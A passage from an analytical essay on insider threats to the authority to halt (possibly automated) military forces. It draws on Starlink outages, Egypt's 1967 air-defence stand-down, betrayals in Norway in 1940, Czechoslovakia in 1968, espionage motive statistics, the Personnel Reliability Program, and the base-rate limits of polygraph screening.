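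Ukrainian troops attacked in the eastern Zaporizhzhia region on 8 and 9 February, and two figures are widely quoted for the ground Ukraine regained. BSS's *Ukraine made fastest battlefield gain in 2.5 years last week* (2026) reports the smaller one, 201 square kilometres recaptured between 11 and 15 February, which the news agency AFP calculated from the Institute for the Study of War's data. Only 72 of these were in areas that Kyiv and military analysts considered under Russian control. Moscow had claimed the other 129. The larger figure, roughly 400 square kilometres, comes from the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve and covers January to March, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

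Neither figure measures the effect of the block alone. A more cautious estimate quoted by The Insider put the Ukrainian advance at 49 square kilometres. Some of the gains may also predate the block. A soldier quoted by Gwara Media laughed at the news that Ukraine had just liberated settlements that he said it had held for two months. Ukraine had moved large numbers of troops to the area beforehand, which could explain part of the advance. Euromaidan Press' *Pentagon* (2026) points to another possible cause, a Kremlin crackdown on Telegram, which Russian soldiers had also been using to communicate.

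The block probably helped the Ukrainian advance. NATO officials linked the two directly, and the Institute for the Study of War thought Ukrainian forces were likely taking advantage of the Russians' lost connection in their counterattacks. Ukraine also knew roughly when the block would come, as an attacker with an insider's help would. But nobody has separated the effect of the block from that of the extra troops. In March, American intelligence still judged that Russia had the overall advantage in most aspects of the war.

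An automated force might lose more in an hour than either army did when Starlink went off. Both cut-offs stopped only communications. A soldier without Starlink can still fire a rifle, and a commander can send a messenger, but a halted missile battery cannot shoot at all. An automated force might recover sooner, though, because its own side would control when the halt was lifted and the weapons would be intact, whereas Russia had to replace an entire service.

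Both cut-offs also came from outside the affected state, not from one of its own officials who had turned. Musk ran a foreign supplier, and in 2026 Russia's enemy arranged the block with the same supplier. The Russians therefore did not have to work out whether one of their own commanders had betrayed them. Noticing and verifying take up half of the 50 minutes in the invented raid, and the Starlink cases don't show how long those steps would take after a betrayal.

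### Egypt's air defences on 5 June 1967

In an older case, from Egypt, an order held back the weapons themselves. On the first morning of the Six-Day War, Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground while Egypt's two most senior air and military commanders were in a plane. One of them, Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer, the commander-in-chief, had flown out to inspect troops in the Sinai. Anwar Sadat, who later became president, wrote in his memoirs that it was normal to order all anti-aircraft missile batteries to suspend fire while Amer was in the air, and that Israel attacked at exactly that time (published in French as *À la recherche d'une identité*, 1978).

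Sadat blamed Amer for the defeat, so his account alone would be weak evidence, but other accounts support the main facts. Eric Hammel's minute-by-minute history also says Amer was in the air when the bombs began to fall at 7:45 Israeli time, with the air force chief, Mohammed Sidki Mahmoud, beside him. Bennion Kearny's *The Six Day War* reports an order to stand down the air defences in case they locked on to the commanders' plane by mistake. Some other histories say the commanders feared that disloyal Egyptian troops would shoot it down on purpose. If so, Egypt held back its air defences partly out of fear of insiders.

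The evidence that Egypt's batteries were restricted is therefore fairly good. The restriction seems to have been a precaution to protect Egyptian commanders that coincided with an attack, and these accounts contain no sign that Israel arranged it. The intent was different from that of Vidkun Quisling, who called on Norwegians to stop resisting the German invasion in 1940.

It is much less clear that the restriction changed the result. The Israeli jets came in below Egyptian radar and, according to Hammel, nearly 4,000 feet below the height at which Egypt's missiles were effective, so even batteries with permission to fire would have had little chance of hitting them. Some guns did fire, and at Luxor they hit an Israeli bomber. Al Majalla's *The 1967 Naksa relived through the memoirs of Abdel Nasser’s top generals* reports that former vice-president Abdul Latif al-Baghdadi recorded heavy anti-aircraft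 fire near his house at 8:45 Egyptian time, just as the attack began.

Egypt was also unready for reasons unrelated to Amer's flight, so Sadat's remark that the war began and ended while Amer was in the air overstates the flight's importance. Egypt's last fighter patrol had landed ten minutes before the attack, nearly all its pilots were at breakfast, and many senior officers were on their way to work. Jordan sent a coded warning that Israeli planes were heading for Egypt, but the former foreign minister Mahmud Riad recalled that Egypt had changed its ciphers that day and could not read it in time.

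The morning is better evidence of how short a decisive period can be. Each Israeli wave had seven minutes over its targets, and a new wave arrived every ten minutes. Hammel writes that only eight pairs of Egyptian interceptors tried to take off in the first 80 minutes, and that the Israelis destroyed them all before they reached the ends of their runways. The chief of staff, Mohammad Fawzi, later said Egypt lost 85% of its air force within four hours.

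The flight also made it harder to lift the restriction. The two men with the most authority to release the batteries were on the plane the restriction was meant to protect, and they lost radio contact with Kabrit air base as the bombs fell. By Sadat's account, Amer landed about an hour after the war started.

By the time Amer landed, lifting the restriction could not have restored much, because the Israelis had bombed the runways first. Twenty Egyptian fighters based at Hurghada, in the south, took off and flew north to help. Israeli fighters shot down four of them, and the rest ran low on fuel. Bombs had disabled every runway within range, and most of these planes were wrecked or badly damaged when they tried to land among the craters.

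## How an official is bought, coerced, persuaded or recruited

Egypt restricted its missile batteries in 1967 without an enemy having to corrupt an officer. An enemy that can't rely on such a coincidence needs someone with halt authority who will stop the force at the right moment. Intelligence services have long recruited people to betray their employers, and a common list of the motives they exploit is money, ideology, coercion and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the list to Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979.

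No holder of halt authority is known to have been corrupted, so the evidence comes from officers who sold secrets or promises, and from bank managers, bodyguards and nuclear workers. It is better evidence about motives than about methods, because most spies have to serve an enemy for months or years, while a holder would have to do so only once.

### Money

The nearest military example of a bribe for inaction is the case of Hsiang Te-en, a Taiwanese army colonel who commanded a garrison battalion on Kinmen, an island just off the Chinese coast. After his divorce in 2018, Shao Wei-chiang, a travel agent on the island, persuaded him to stay in the army and work for China, according to Taiwan News. Hsiang promised to surrender if China attacked, and he posed in uniform with a written pledge of support. In return he received NT$40,000 a month, or about US$1,300. Taipei Times (2023) puts the total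 at NT$560,000, or 14 months' pay at that rate, and reports that he also tried to win over other officers. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected his last appeal in December 2023, which made his sentence of seven and a half years final, Taiwan News reported.

The courts convicted Hsiang over a promise to surrender his troops, which he never had to keep. Nobody knows whether he would have kept it, and he may have thought he was taking money for nothing. But at that price an enemy can afford to buy many such promises and expect most to be broken. If one official with halt authority can stop a whole force, the enemy needs only one of them to keep the promise.

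Hsiang asked for his photograph to be sent to the Chinese city of Xiamen and used it to support his request for payment, according to Taiwan News. The buyer can also use such a photograph to blackmail the official, who can no longer back out without risking exposure.

Bribery can leave traces in bank records, debts and spending, but a payment of US$1,300 a month might not visibly change how a colonel lives. Personal trouble may be easier to notice. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, wanted $50,000 to pay off his debts. He later explained why the money mattered to him: "It said Rick Ames was not a failure." A background check at appointment would miss debts, a divorce or disappointment that came ten years later.

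### Threats

A holder who acts under threat may have been loyal until that day. In Northern Ireland in 2004, thieves disguised as policemen went to the homes of two Northern Bank managers and took their families hostage. The vault opened only if two managers worked together, so the thieves forced both to help and left with about £26 million. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a study of security failures written for managers of nuclear sites, point out that no background check or monitoring can stop people from acting to protect their families. They cite a review of major crimes that found such threats often succeed.

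Prosecutors later charged one of the bank managers with taking part willingly and alleged that the kidnapping of his family was a sham. He denied it and was acquitted. Investigators would face the same difficulty after a suspicious halt, because an officer who had taken a bribe might invent a threat, and a real victim might have to prove one in court.

Threats are better suited to forcing a halt than to espionage. A foreign service that wants secrets for ten years has to keep its victim frightened throughout, and the victim may go to the police at any point. Kidnappers who want a halt order need to hold a family for only a few hours. A government can also make the threat itself, as Moscow did to Czechoslovakia's defence minister in 1968.

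The warning signs are few and come late. A spouse might stop answering the phone, or the holder might sound strained. Duty staff could check on holders' families during an alert, and a state could move the families somewhere guarded before a crisis peaks. Keeping the holders' names secret would also help, since kidnappers have to know whom to threaten. The duress code, which raises a silent alarm, is useful only if the holder trusts the rescuers, because someone who expects a clumsy rescue to get their children killed will enter the ordinary PIN.

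### Belief

Other insiders act because they think they are right. Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades out of commitment to its revolution, without taking money. In 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, a South African insider at the Koeberg nuclear plant who was working with the African National Congress, set off explosives on the reactor vessel before the plant began operating.

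Beliefs can also change after a person has earned trust. In June 1984 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, sent forces against Sikh separatists who had occupied the Golden Temple in Amritsar. Officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her residence, but she refused because she thought it would damage her reputation as a secular leader. Two of the bodyguards, one of them a long-serving guard and her personal favourite, shot her dead that October. Bunn and Sagan criticise leaders who overrule security staff for political reasons, but moving every Sikh guard would also have meant suspecting many loyal people because of two.

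Giving a halt order may appeal to people who would never plant a bomb, because they can see it as preventing killing. The officer at the strait might believe that the island will fall anyway and that a quick defeat would spare its cities. An officer who believed this could send the drones home with a clear conscience, and might not consider it treason. An enemy looking for a sympathizer with halt authority therefore probably has more candidates than one looking for an assassin.

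Insiders who act out of belief leave no trail of payments, and punishment may not deter them, but they often talk about their views. Nidal Hasan, a U.S. Army psychiatrist, had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and superiors for years before he killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Yet all his formal evaluations were positive. Removing an officer took a great deal of work, the army was short of psychiatrists, and he was about to transfer to another base. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew that he had exchanged emails with a suspected terrorist, but each thought the other was monitoring him.

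Staff at nuclear plants have missed similar signs. Sharif Mobley worked at five American plants between 2002 and 2008 and told union colleagues to "look out" if a holy war came. Apparently none of them reported it, although the rules required them to. Police in Yemen arrested him in 2010 over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda, and he allegedly shot a guard while trying to escape. Nothing suggests that he sabotaged a plant.

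### Recruitment by a foreign service

A foreign intelligence service can combine money, threats and appeals to belief, and can spend years recruiting an official. The target often meets a friend or business contact before meeting an intelligence officer. In 2019 a Taiwanese businessman, Chung Shun-ho, invited Colonel Chang Ming-che of Taiwan's air force on a free trip to Bali, where three Chinese officers were waiting, according to Taiwan News. Chang was a department director at the Air Force Academy. He received NT$1.34 million (about US$42,600) over the next four years, according to prosecutors cited by Focus Taiwan (2026).

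In January 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Chang's 11-year sentence for recruiting spies but sent the charges of leaking military secrets back to a lower court, according to Taipei Times (2026). The material he allegedly supplied included sensitive information about military staff. An intelligence service looking for a holder of halt authority to corrupt would want this information because it could show who is in debt, who has just missed a promotion and who has children at school.

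Recruiters also use gifts, because a person who accepts a small favour usually feels obliged to return it. The recruiter can then ask for more, slowly enough that no single step feels like treason. Taipei Times (2024) describes two retired Taiwanese air force officers, one a former major general, who accepted gifts and free trips to China from a Hong Kong man. Both received suspended sentences for helping, or trying to help, a Chinese intelligence agent recruit sources.

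Some targets don't know whom they are serving. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, gave secret documents to Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman who took him to restaurants and paid for his gambling in Las Vegas. Kuo hinted at a lucrative partnership once Bergersen retired and claimed the information was going to Taiwan, a friendly government, but it went to China. Intelligence officers call this a *false flag* recruitment.

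A false-flag approach could exploit a holder's loyalty to the state. Someone posing as an allied diplomat might tell the officer at the strait that the fleet is on exercise, that the drones have misread it and that only a halt can prevent an accidental war. An officer who believed this would send the halt order out of duty. Vetting for disloyalty would not catch this, because the officer is loyal. Requiring holders to confirm any such request through a second channel would be more useful.

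Recruitment usually leaves more traces than a threat. Colleagues can see paid holidays, a new friend who is curious about the officer's job, and an offer of consulting work after retirement. Rules can require officers to report these, though the officers with the most to hide are the least likely to comply.

### Motives in American espionage cases

The best public figures on motive come from the Pentagon's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analysed 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Where people had several motives, coders judged from public sources which was the main one.

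| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Resentment, usually over work | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Wish to please someone | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **People** | **68** | **74** | **67** |

Money was the main motive for 63% of offenders who began in the 1980s, but for only 37% of those who began after 1990. Loyalty to another country or cause rose to 35%, partly because the most recent group counts more people who leaked to the press, broke export controls or acted as unregistered foreign agents. Even so, a state that monitored only the bank accounts of officials with halt authority would be looking for a minority of the likely cases.

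Many of the spies were never paid. In the most recent group, 34 of the 50 people whose payments are known received nothing. Over the whole period, about half of the unpaid spies were caught before they could deliver anything, and about a quarter acted from loyalty or ideology and did not ask for payment.

Of the offenders since 1990, 59% volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 59% of the others, and friends or relatives recruited the rest. Counterintelligence officers who watch foreign agents would miss many of these approaches, and there would be no approach to detect if an official with halt authority decided alone to help the enemy.

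Coercion was the main motive in only 5 of the 209 cases, all of which began before 1980, but of all the figures these are the least reassuring for halt authority. Most of the 209 cases involved stealing information, often over long periods, and threats work poorly for that. The database also covers only people whom the authorities identified as spies, so it leaves out anyone who reported a threat at once and never became one. Bank robberies that are over in one night may be a better guide to how often threats would produce a halt.

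### Acting once

Counterintelligence services catch spies largely because spies repeatedly remove documents, meet handlers and collect money. Surveillance and tips account for about three-fifths of the known methods of detection in Herbig's data. The FBI found Kuo through the address book of another suspected Chinese agent, then followed him, tapped his telephone and filmed him paying Bergersen in a rented car.

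Even so, detection is often slow. Of the Americans who began spying after 1990, the authorities stopped 28% before they passed anything and another 21% within a year. A third spied for one to five years, and 18% for longer. Catching a spy late still prevents further theft, but a holder of halt authority who sends one halt order may have done all the intended damage before an investigation begins.

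A spy who works at headquarters also has a career to protect, which encourages some caution. An official who holds halt authority can instead plan to leave. If the invasion succeeds, the new government may reward the official, and the courts that would have tried them may no longer exist.

An invented model shows how this weakens deterrence. Suppose the holder expects a reward *R* if the attack succeeds and a punishment *L* if it fails, and thinks the attack will succeed with probability *q* after a halt. A holder acting only on self-interest would order the halt if *qR* > (1 − *q*)*L*. To deter the holder, the punishment must be greater than the reward if *q* is 50%, and more than four times the reward if *q* is 80%. The more completely one halt disarms the state, the higher *q* is and the less the threat of punishment deters the holder. Keeping a force able to fight after a halt would therefore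 also make its holders harder to tempt.

The enemy can test a spy by checking the first documents he supplies, but testing whether a holder of halt authority will freeze the force would give the plan away. This may be why Hsiang's paymasters wanted a signed pledge and paid him monthly, though such precautions leave evidence. The enemy also has to tell the holder when to act, and probably has to send that message when counterintelligence is most alert, unless the two have agreed on a public signal such as the fleet leaving port.

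An insider who already holds a security post can monitor efforts to catch him. Robert Hanssen, an FBI officer who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether he was under investigation. He also avoided transfers within the bureau that would have required a polygraph. An official with halt authority who knows how headquarters investigates halts could prepare an explanation that takes hours to disprove.

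### Vetting and the Personnel Reliability Program

Vetting usually starts with a background investigation. Continuous monitoring is meant to catch later changes through police records, credit reports, travel and the observations of colleagues. The most demanding public example is the Personnel Reliability Program, which the United States applies to people who work with nuclear weapons. Its rules are in the Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022).

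A commander or other certifying official must judge each candidate's reliability. The official reviews the candidate's personnel file and security investigation, which investigators repeat every five years, and interviews the candidate in person. Medical staff review the candidate's health records. Everyone in the Program takes drug tests, and people in certain command-and-control posts also face random polygraph tests. Once certified, members must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. The certifying official can suspend a member for three months at first, and for up to a year in total, without starting permanent removal.

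The Program also covers people whose job is to disable weapons. It classifies positions that involve setting or checking the codes of a nuclear weapon's built-in disabling system as "critical", the stricter of its two categories. This is probably the closest existing model for vetting holders of halt authority.

The Air Force worries about people who would block a legitimate launch as well as those who might attempt an illegitimate one. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article about intercontinental missiles, explains that the Program is meant to remove people who would be "less likely to turn keys when ordered". If one crew tries to inhibit an authorised launch, other crews can override it.

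A state could not apply that standard unchanged to halt authority. A holder has to be willing to stop the force when it is about to fire on a ferry, even if superiors are demanding action. Selecting only people who never hesitate to fight would reduce false halts but increase missed ones. The useful screening questions are about secret obligations and contacts, not whether the candidate dislikes killing.

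Seniority is another problem, because a general with halt authority may have few colleagues who would dare to report a change in behaviour. Such a change is hard to hide in a missile crew, whose members share a small control centre. The manual partly addresses this by requiring members who work without routine observation to agree to reviews of their records, including medical, police and credit records. The head of U.S. Strategic Command also personally certifies some of the generals and admirals who perform airborne launch duties.

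There seems to be no public count of the insiders the Program has stopped, so its value is hard to measure. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by GAO, the U.S. Congress's audit office, describes 2014 reviews that found the military's reliability programmes too complex and burdensome. Frequent inspections had led nuclear units to focus more on passing them than on whether their people were reliable. The armed services later simplified the procedures, and the Air Force adopted a second set of standards for its guards.

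Monitoring can miss a problem for months, as it did with a drug ring among airmen who guarded nuclear missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. Members of the ring bought, used and distributed LSD and other illegal drugs before investigators acted in March 2016. The air force disciplined fourteen airmen, and courts-martial convicted six of using or distributing LSD, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). Nobody accused them of taking drugs on duty. Separate standards for guards may have applied to them, so the case is weak evidence against the Program.

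Maine Public's *Air Force Uncovered LSD Use Among Airmen Guarding Nuclear Missiles* (2018) reported that the Pentagon had stopped screening for LSD, so routine tests would not have detected it, though they might have detected some of the other drugs. An airman's careless social media post helped investigators. According to Air Force Times' *14 airmen at Wyoming nuke base probed for drug use* (2016), the general in charge credited an airman who had reported his suspicions about another. Both accounts may be true, and in both the discovery depended on what other people happened to see.

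Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 97% of the saboteurs had already worried supervisors or co-workers, but their organisations ignored it. In 92% of cases the sabotage followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal or a demotion. Fair treatment and a working complaints process may therefore prevent some betrayals more cheaply than surveillance. But the study looked only at saboteurs, so it doesn't show how often the same warning signs appear in loyal employees, many of whom also quarrel with their managers and behave oddly after losing a promotion.

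### Why screening mostly flags loyal people

Even a good test for disloyal officials produces mostly false alarms when few officials are disloyal. Suppose an enemy has turned 1 official in 1,000, and a test flags 80% of the turned officials but also 5% of the loyal ones. Among 10,000 officials, ten work for the enemy, and the test flags eight of them and misses two. It also wrongly flags about 500 of the 9,990 loyal officials. Only 8 of the roughly 508 officials flagged, or about 1.6%, work for the enemy.

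The polygraph, which infers lying from changes in heart rate, breathing and similar signs, does worse. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of American scientists, gives a similar example with ten spies among 10,000 employees, and assumes a more accurate test than the research gave reason to expect. If the test were set to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail it, so about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. A more lenient setting would reduce the false alarms to 39 but let eight of the spies pass.

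The committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies of specific incidents, usually mock crimes, where the examiner can ask about a particular act. Polygraph tests in such cases could separate liars from truthful people at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". Screening is harder, because the examiner has to ask vague questions about a whole career, and people can train themselves to alter their responses. Ames passed his polygraph tests while spying.

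The committee concluded that the test was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. It acknowledged that people who believe in the polygraph may confess or avoid sensitive jobs, but warned that too much faith in the test could lead agencies to relax other precautions. The U.S. Energy Department, whose screening had prompted the review, later cut the number of employees subject to polygraph screening from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

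Giving a second test to everyone who fails the first would reduce the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the invented test and its mistakes were independent, about 6 traitors and 25 loyal officials would fail both. Roughly one in five of those people would be traitors, but nearly four of the ten traitors would have gone undetected. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since whatever makes a loyal person nervous in one interview may do so in the next. The committee thought combining methods should help in principle but found no serious studies of it.

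False positives are easier to manage when few people are tested. If a state has 20 holders, a test that wrongly flags 5% of loyal people will flag about one of them in each round. The state can move that person to other work during an investigation, as the Personnel Reliability Program's suspensions allow, without disrupting thousands of careers. It needs enough reserve holders that someone can still order a halt during a suspension, and it has to treat suspended holders fairly, or holders will hide their problems.

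The same small group is also a better target, so its rate may be far higher than 1 in 1,000. If a determined enemy had a 1 in 100 chance of turning each holder, the chance that at least one of the 20 was working for it would be about 18%. Replacing anyone who failed the hypothetical test with someone who had passed would cut that to about 4%. No existing test is known to be that accurate, and none could identify a holder who is loyal when tested but whose family the enemy seizes a month later.

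## Insiders who disarmed their own side

In Norway, Czechoslovakia, Afghanistan and Crimea, people whom the defenders trusted, or who claimed to speak for them, told soldiers not to fight or had weapons disabled as an invader arrived. None of these cases involved an automated force, but they are useful because historians and reporters recorded who obeyed, who objected and how quickly, all of which automation would change.

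### Norway, April 1940

Germany invaded Norway early on 9 April 1940. At 19:30 that day, Vidkun Quisling, a former defence minister who led a small Norwegian Nazi party, announced on the radio that he had taken over the government, according to WWII Norge's hour-by-hour timeline, *April 1940*. He had no legal authority to do so. He claimed that Johan Nygaardsvold's elected government had resigned, but it had only left Oslo.

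The published text of the speech, *Den nasjonale regjering har overtatt makten* (Quisling, 1940), contains no explicit order to stop Norway's mobilisation, although many accounts say the speech cancelled it. Quisling condemned the government for mobilising and for giving the forces a pointless order to resist. He called further resistance a criminal destruction of life and property, and told officers in every service to obey only his government or face serious personal consequences. An officer who believed him would still have stopped mobilising. The speech was closer to impersonation than to an insider's order, because Quisling had no command and needed his listeners to believe he held the office he claimed.

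Several of the ministers Quisling named wanted no part in his government. According to Borgersrud's *9 April revised* (2014), a review of Norwegian scholarship on the invasion, Quisling had outlined a coup to Adolf Hitler in December 1939 in which Major Ragnvald Hvoslef, the new commander of an army base near Oslo, would send troops into the capital. Quisling named Hvoslef defence minister on 9 April. Within days, The China Mail's *The Land Battle* (1940) reported that Hvoslef had resigned, reached Stockholm and flown to join the Norwegian army. Worm-Müller's *Riksrådsforhandlingene I* (1941), a broadcast from London, listed others who stayed away or pleaded ignorance. The Germans dismissed the cabinet on 14 April before it had met, according to *Illegal Vidkun Quisling government in Oslo 1940* on the Norwegian government's website, Regjeringen.no.

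A rival authority answered Quisling quickly. About two hours after he spoke, the Norwegian parliament met in a school gymnasium at Elverum, north of Oslo, and gave the government wide powers to act for the country. On 10 April a British radio bulletin warned that the Oslo appeal was a German trick. *Norway's Stand*, in New Zealand's digital newspaper archive Papers Past, reports that by 11 April Nygaardsvold had publicly rejected the German demands and King Haakon had declared his full support. General Ruge became the army's commander-in-chief the same day, according to Pen and Sword Books' *This day in 1940*. The answer came within two days, which was fast enough because mobilising an army takes longer. On 15 April a British report in the Auckland Star's *High Morale* (1940) described mobilisation as going satisfactorily despite difficulties, though the British government had a wartime motive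 to sound optimistic.

Quisling may have helped the defence. Shortly before his broadcast, parliament had decided to negotiate with the Germans, and it chose three negotiators that night. Germany then demanded that the king accept a government chosen by Hitler, which left little to negotiate. Worm-Müller was speaking as a propagandist when he argued that Quisling had united Norway against himself, but German sources support the claim. Borgersrud writes that Quisling's backers in Berlin were criticised because his government had provoked more resistance, and that Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister, thought Germany would have been "much further" without him. Without the broadcast, some settlement would probably have been more likely.

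#### Trondheim

Unlike Quisling, Major-General Jacob Laurantzon had real authority, as commander of the army's 5th Division, which defended the region around Trondheim. On 9 April he instructed his troops not to fight. About 1,700 German troops landed there, according to a British official history on ibiblio, and Laurantzon gave them the city's large stocks of weapons and ammunition. *Unngå å irritere fienden* ("Avoid irritating the enemy"), a sharply critical book (Borgersrud, 1981), concludes that this made mobilisation impossible in that part of the region. The Germans later used some of the equipment against Norwegian troops at Hegra fort.

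General Laurantzon also wanted to report to the German commander, but Håkon Five, the governor of the neighbouring county, stopped him. Governor Five and two colonels had Laurantzon removed on 27 April, 18 days after his order and too late to recover the weapons.

Laurantzon may have made the most difference of all the Norwegian officers who gave in. The German plan put small groups ashore hundreds of kilometres apart, so each was vulnerable until reinforcements came. If he had moved the weapons out of Trondheim, local units could have armed themselves and contained the landing force for a time. They could hardly have kept the Germans out of the city itself, because the warships had already passed the forts at Agdenes, which guarded the entrance to the fjord.

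The forts had plenty of warning. One fort commander, Captain Øyvin Lange, sounded the alarm, but the officer in charge of all the forts, Lieutenant Colonel F. Jacobsen, cancelled it and went home to bed. No battery was ready when the ships arrived. One battery's firing mechanism failed before it eventually opened fire, and the first German salvo knocked out its searchlights. At dawn, men at another fort saw two destroyers landing infantry but were ordered not to shoot. Jacobsen later told a commission of inquiry that he had been stalling by not "irritating" the Germans. He surrendered two of the forts with their guns intact, and two days later German gunners used those guns to turn back British ships.

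Borgersrud describes both Jacobsen and Lange as strongly pro-German, and Lange published a Nazi book a few months later. Yet Lange sounded the alarm. A security service that had looked only at political sympathies would have suspected both men equally and been wrong about what Lange would do that night. Borgersrud also admits that at Trondheim it is still hard to tell hesitation and stupidity from treason.

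#### The Oslofjord

Admiral J. Smith-Johannsen, who commanded the naval defences of the Oslofjord from the base at Horten, gave in to a threat. Forty or fifty German soldiers reached his headquarters and told him that the cruiser *Lützow* would destroy the town unless he surrendered. He telephoned his superior in Oslo, who left the decision to him. He surrendered, and his staff sent the surrender order to the rest of the district, although the Germans had threatened only Horten.

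At Rauer, a fort farther down the fjord, the commander was preparing to attack a small German landing party that was in serious difficulty. The order to surrender astonished him, but he obeyed it. A correction limiting the surrender to Horten arrived after the garrison had given itself up to the surprised Germans. Without the order, the garrison might well have defeated the landing party and held the fort, at least until more Germans arrived.

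Commander E.A. Tandberg-Hanssen was responsible for the outer fjord. His superior told him to fight for as long as possible and then destroy the guns, but he did not pass this order on and instead told his ships not to resist a stronger enemy. German and Norwegian vessels then patrolled the same waters without shooting at each other.

Disobedience could also help the invaders. At Bolærne, a fort opposite Rauer, the commander ordered his guns to fire live shells as soon as the German ships came within their field of fire. The battery commander disobeyed and fired a blank, then a warning shot. The ships passed unharmed at a range of about 3,600 metres. Farther up the fjord, at Oscarsborg, Colonel Birger Eriksen fired without warning and sank the cruiser *Blücher*, which was carrying the staff who were to take over Oslo. The sinking delayed the Germans long enough for the king, the government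 and almost all of parliament to leave by train. If Eriksen had hesitated too, there might have been nobody free to contradict Quisling that evening.

#### Forged orders

*Treason Denied*, a May 1940 newspaper article on Papers Past, reports that the Norwegian legation in Stockholm blamed forged orders, not treason, for the confusion among Norwegian forces. The legation said that messages from Oslo and other telegraph stations repeatedly told General Carl Johan Erichsen's troops in the south-east that the government wanted them to surrender, which confused commanders until they realised the messages were false. Another false order told troops to avoid provocation and wait for the Germans to attack, which left some detachments unable to defend themselves in time. The fort at Hegra fired on a Norwegian train because a German agent had falsely telegraphed that German soldiers were aboard.

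The legation was defending the army's reputation during a war, and parts of its report are unreliable. The legation claims that the forts at Agdenes could not shoot because the Germans had brought Norwegian fishing boats as a shield, which is hard to reconcile with Borgersrud's account of a cancelled alarm and unready guns. But the stories of treason were often no more reliable. One in Papers Past alleged that somebody had betrayed Norway's naval defences to the German fleet, and fears of fifth columns, or secret enemy supporters, often went well beyond the evidence.

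Forgery and betrayal probably both played a part. The legation's explanation may well be right about Erichsen's troops, but Laurantzon gave his own orders. At Narvik the local commander, Colonel Sundlo, opened talks with the Germans without permission, and Papers Past's *Leader Suspect* reported his arrest soon afterwards. Authenticating orders would have stopped only the forgeries. A 1949 Norwegian directive addressed both problems by telling officers to keep fighting even if an order to stop came in the government's name.

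### Czechoslovakia, August 1968

On the night of 20 August 1968 the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia to end the Prague Spring, a period of liberal reform under the Communist leader Alexander Dubček. As the first troops crossed the border, the Soviet defence minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, telephoned his Czechoslovak counterpart, General Martin Dzúr. Grechko warned that if Czechoslovak soldiers fired "even a single shot", the Soviet army would crush them and Dzúr would "be strung up from a telephone pole and shot". Dzúr ordered all his troops to stay in their barracks, not to use their weapons for any purpose and to give the Soviet forces all necessary assistance.

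This account comes from an unsigned text on Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, which appears to be by Mark Kramer, an American historian of the Cold War. Dzúr's order is better documented than Grechko's exact words. Maskalík (2013), in *Kauzy generálov Jiřího Štiku a Oldřicha Burdu*, an article in a Slovak military history journal, cites a document from the defence ministry's archives, issued on 22 August, in which Dzúr praised the army for following its instructions and its commanders for preventing bloodshed. Dzúr therefore wanted the army to stay passive and was content to take credit for it, but the document is not evidence of a threat.

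As defence minister, Dzúr could use the normal chain of command to prevent armed resistance, and the invaders met none. According to Maskalík, the army was less calm than Dzúr's praise suggested, and many soldiers shared the public's anger. The first senior officers to lose their posts for opposing the invasion included two generals, the General Staff's head of intelligence and the chief of staff of an air defence army whose units might have fired on Soviet aircraft.

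Nobody with the power to overrule Dzúr tried to do so. President Ludvík Svoboda, the commander-in-chief, issued a similar directive after the Soviet ambassador told him about the invasion shortly before midnight, in more cordial terms than Grechko had used with Dzúr. The leadership of the Communist Party and the government also told the army not to fight. If Dzúr had defied Grechko, Svoboda would probably have ordered the troops back to barracks within hours, so it is uncertain how much Dzúr's order mattered. The effect of Grechko's threat is also uncertain. Dzúr and Svoboda reportedly opposed the invasion but thought that fighting would only cause pointless bloodshed, so Dzúr might have given the same order without the threat.

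If a loyal minister had ordered the army to fight, it would have faced nearly 170,000 Soviet troops within hours and eventually about half a million soldiers. The country would most likely still have been occupied, with many more deaths.

The party leadership quickly voted seven to four to condemn the invasion, but it did not speak out against the stand-down. Radio and television repeated the statement for hours. The Hoover Institution's *The Gray Years* describes how civilians took down street names and house numbers to confuse the occupiers. The hardliners whom Moscow expected to form a new government lost their nerve, and Soviet leaders had to negotiate with the reformers they had just arrested. Because the army was kept in barracks, Moscow had military control within a night, but it did not control the government until Dubček left office in April 1969, eight months later.

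### Kabul, December 1979

The Soviet Union used its 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia as a model for Afghanistan. According to Grau's *The Take-Down of Kabul*, an American military study, Soviet personnel already inside the target country were supposed to disable key parts of its armed forces as the invasion began. By 1979 Soviet advisers worked throughout the Afghan forces, down to battalion level. President Hafizullah Amin relied on them and kept asking Moscow for troops to help him against rebels. Moscow agreed to send the troops, but planned to use them to kill and replace him.

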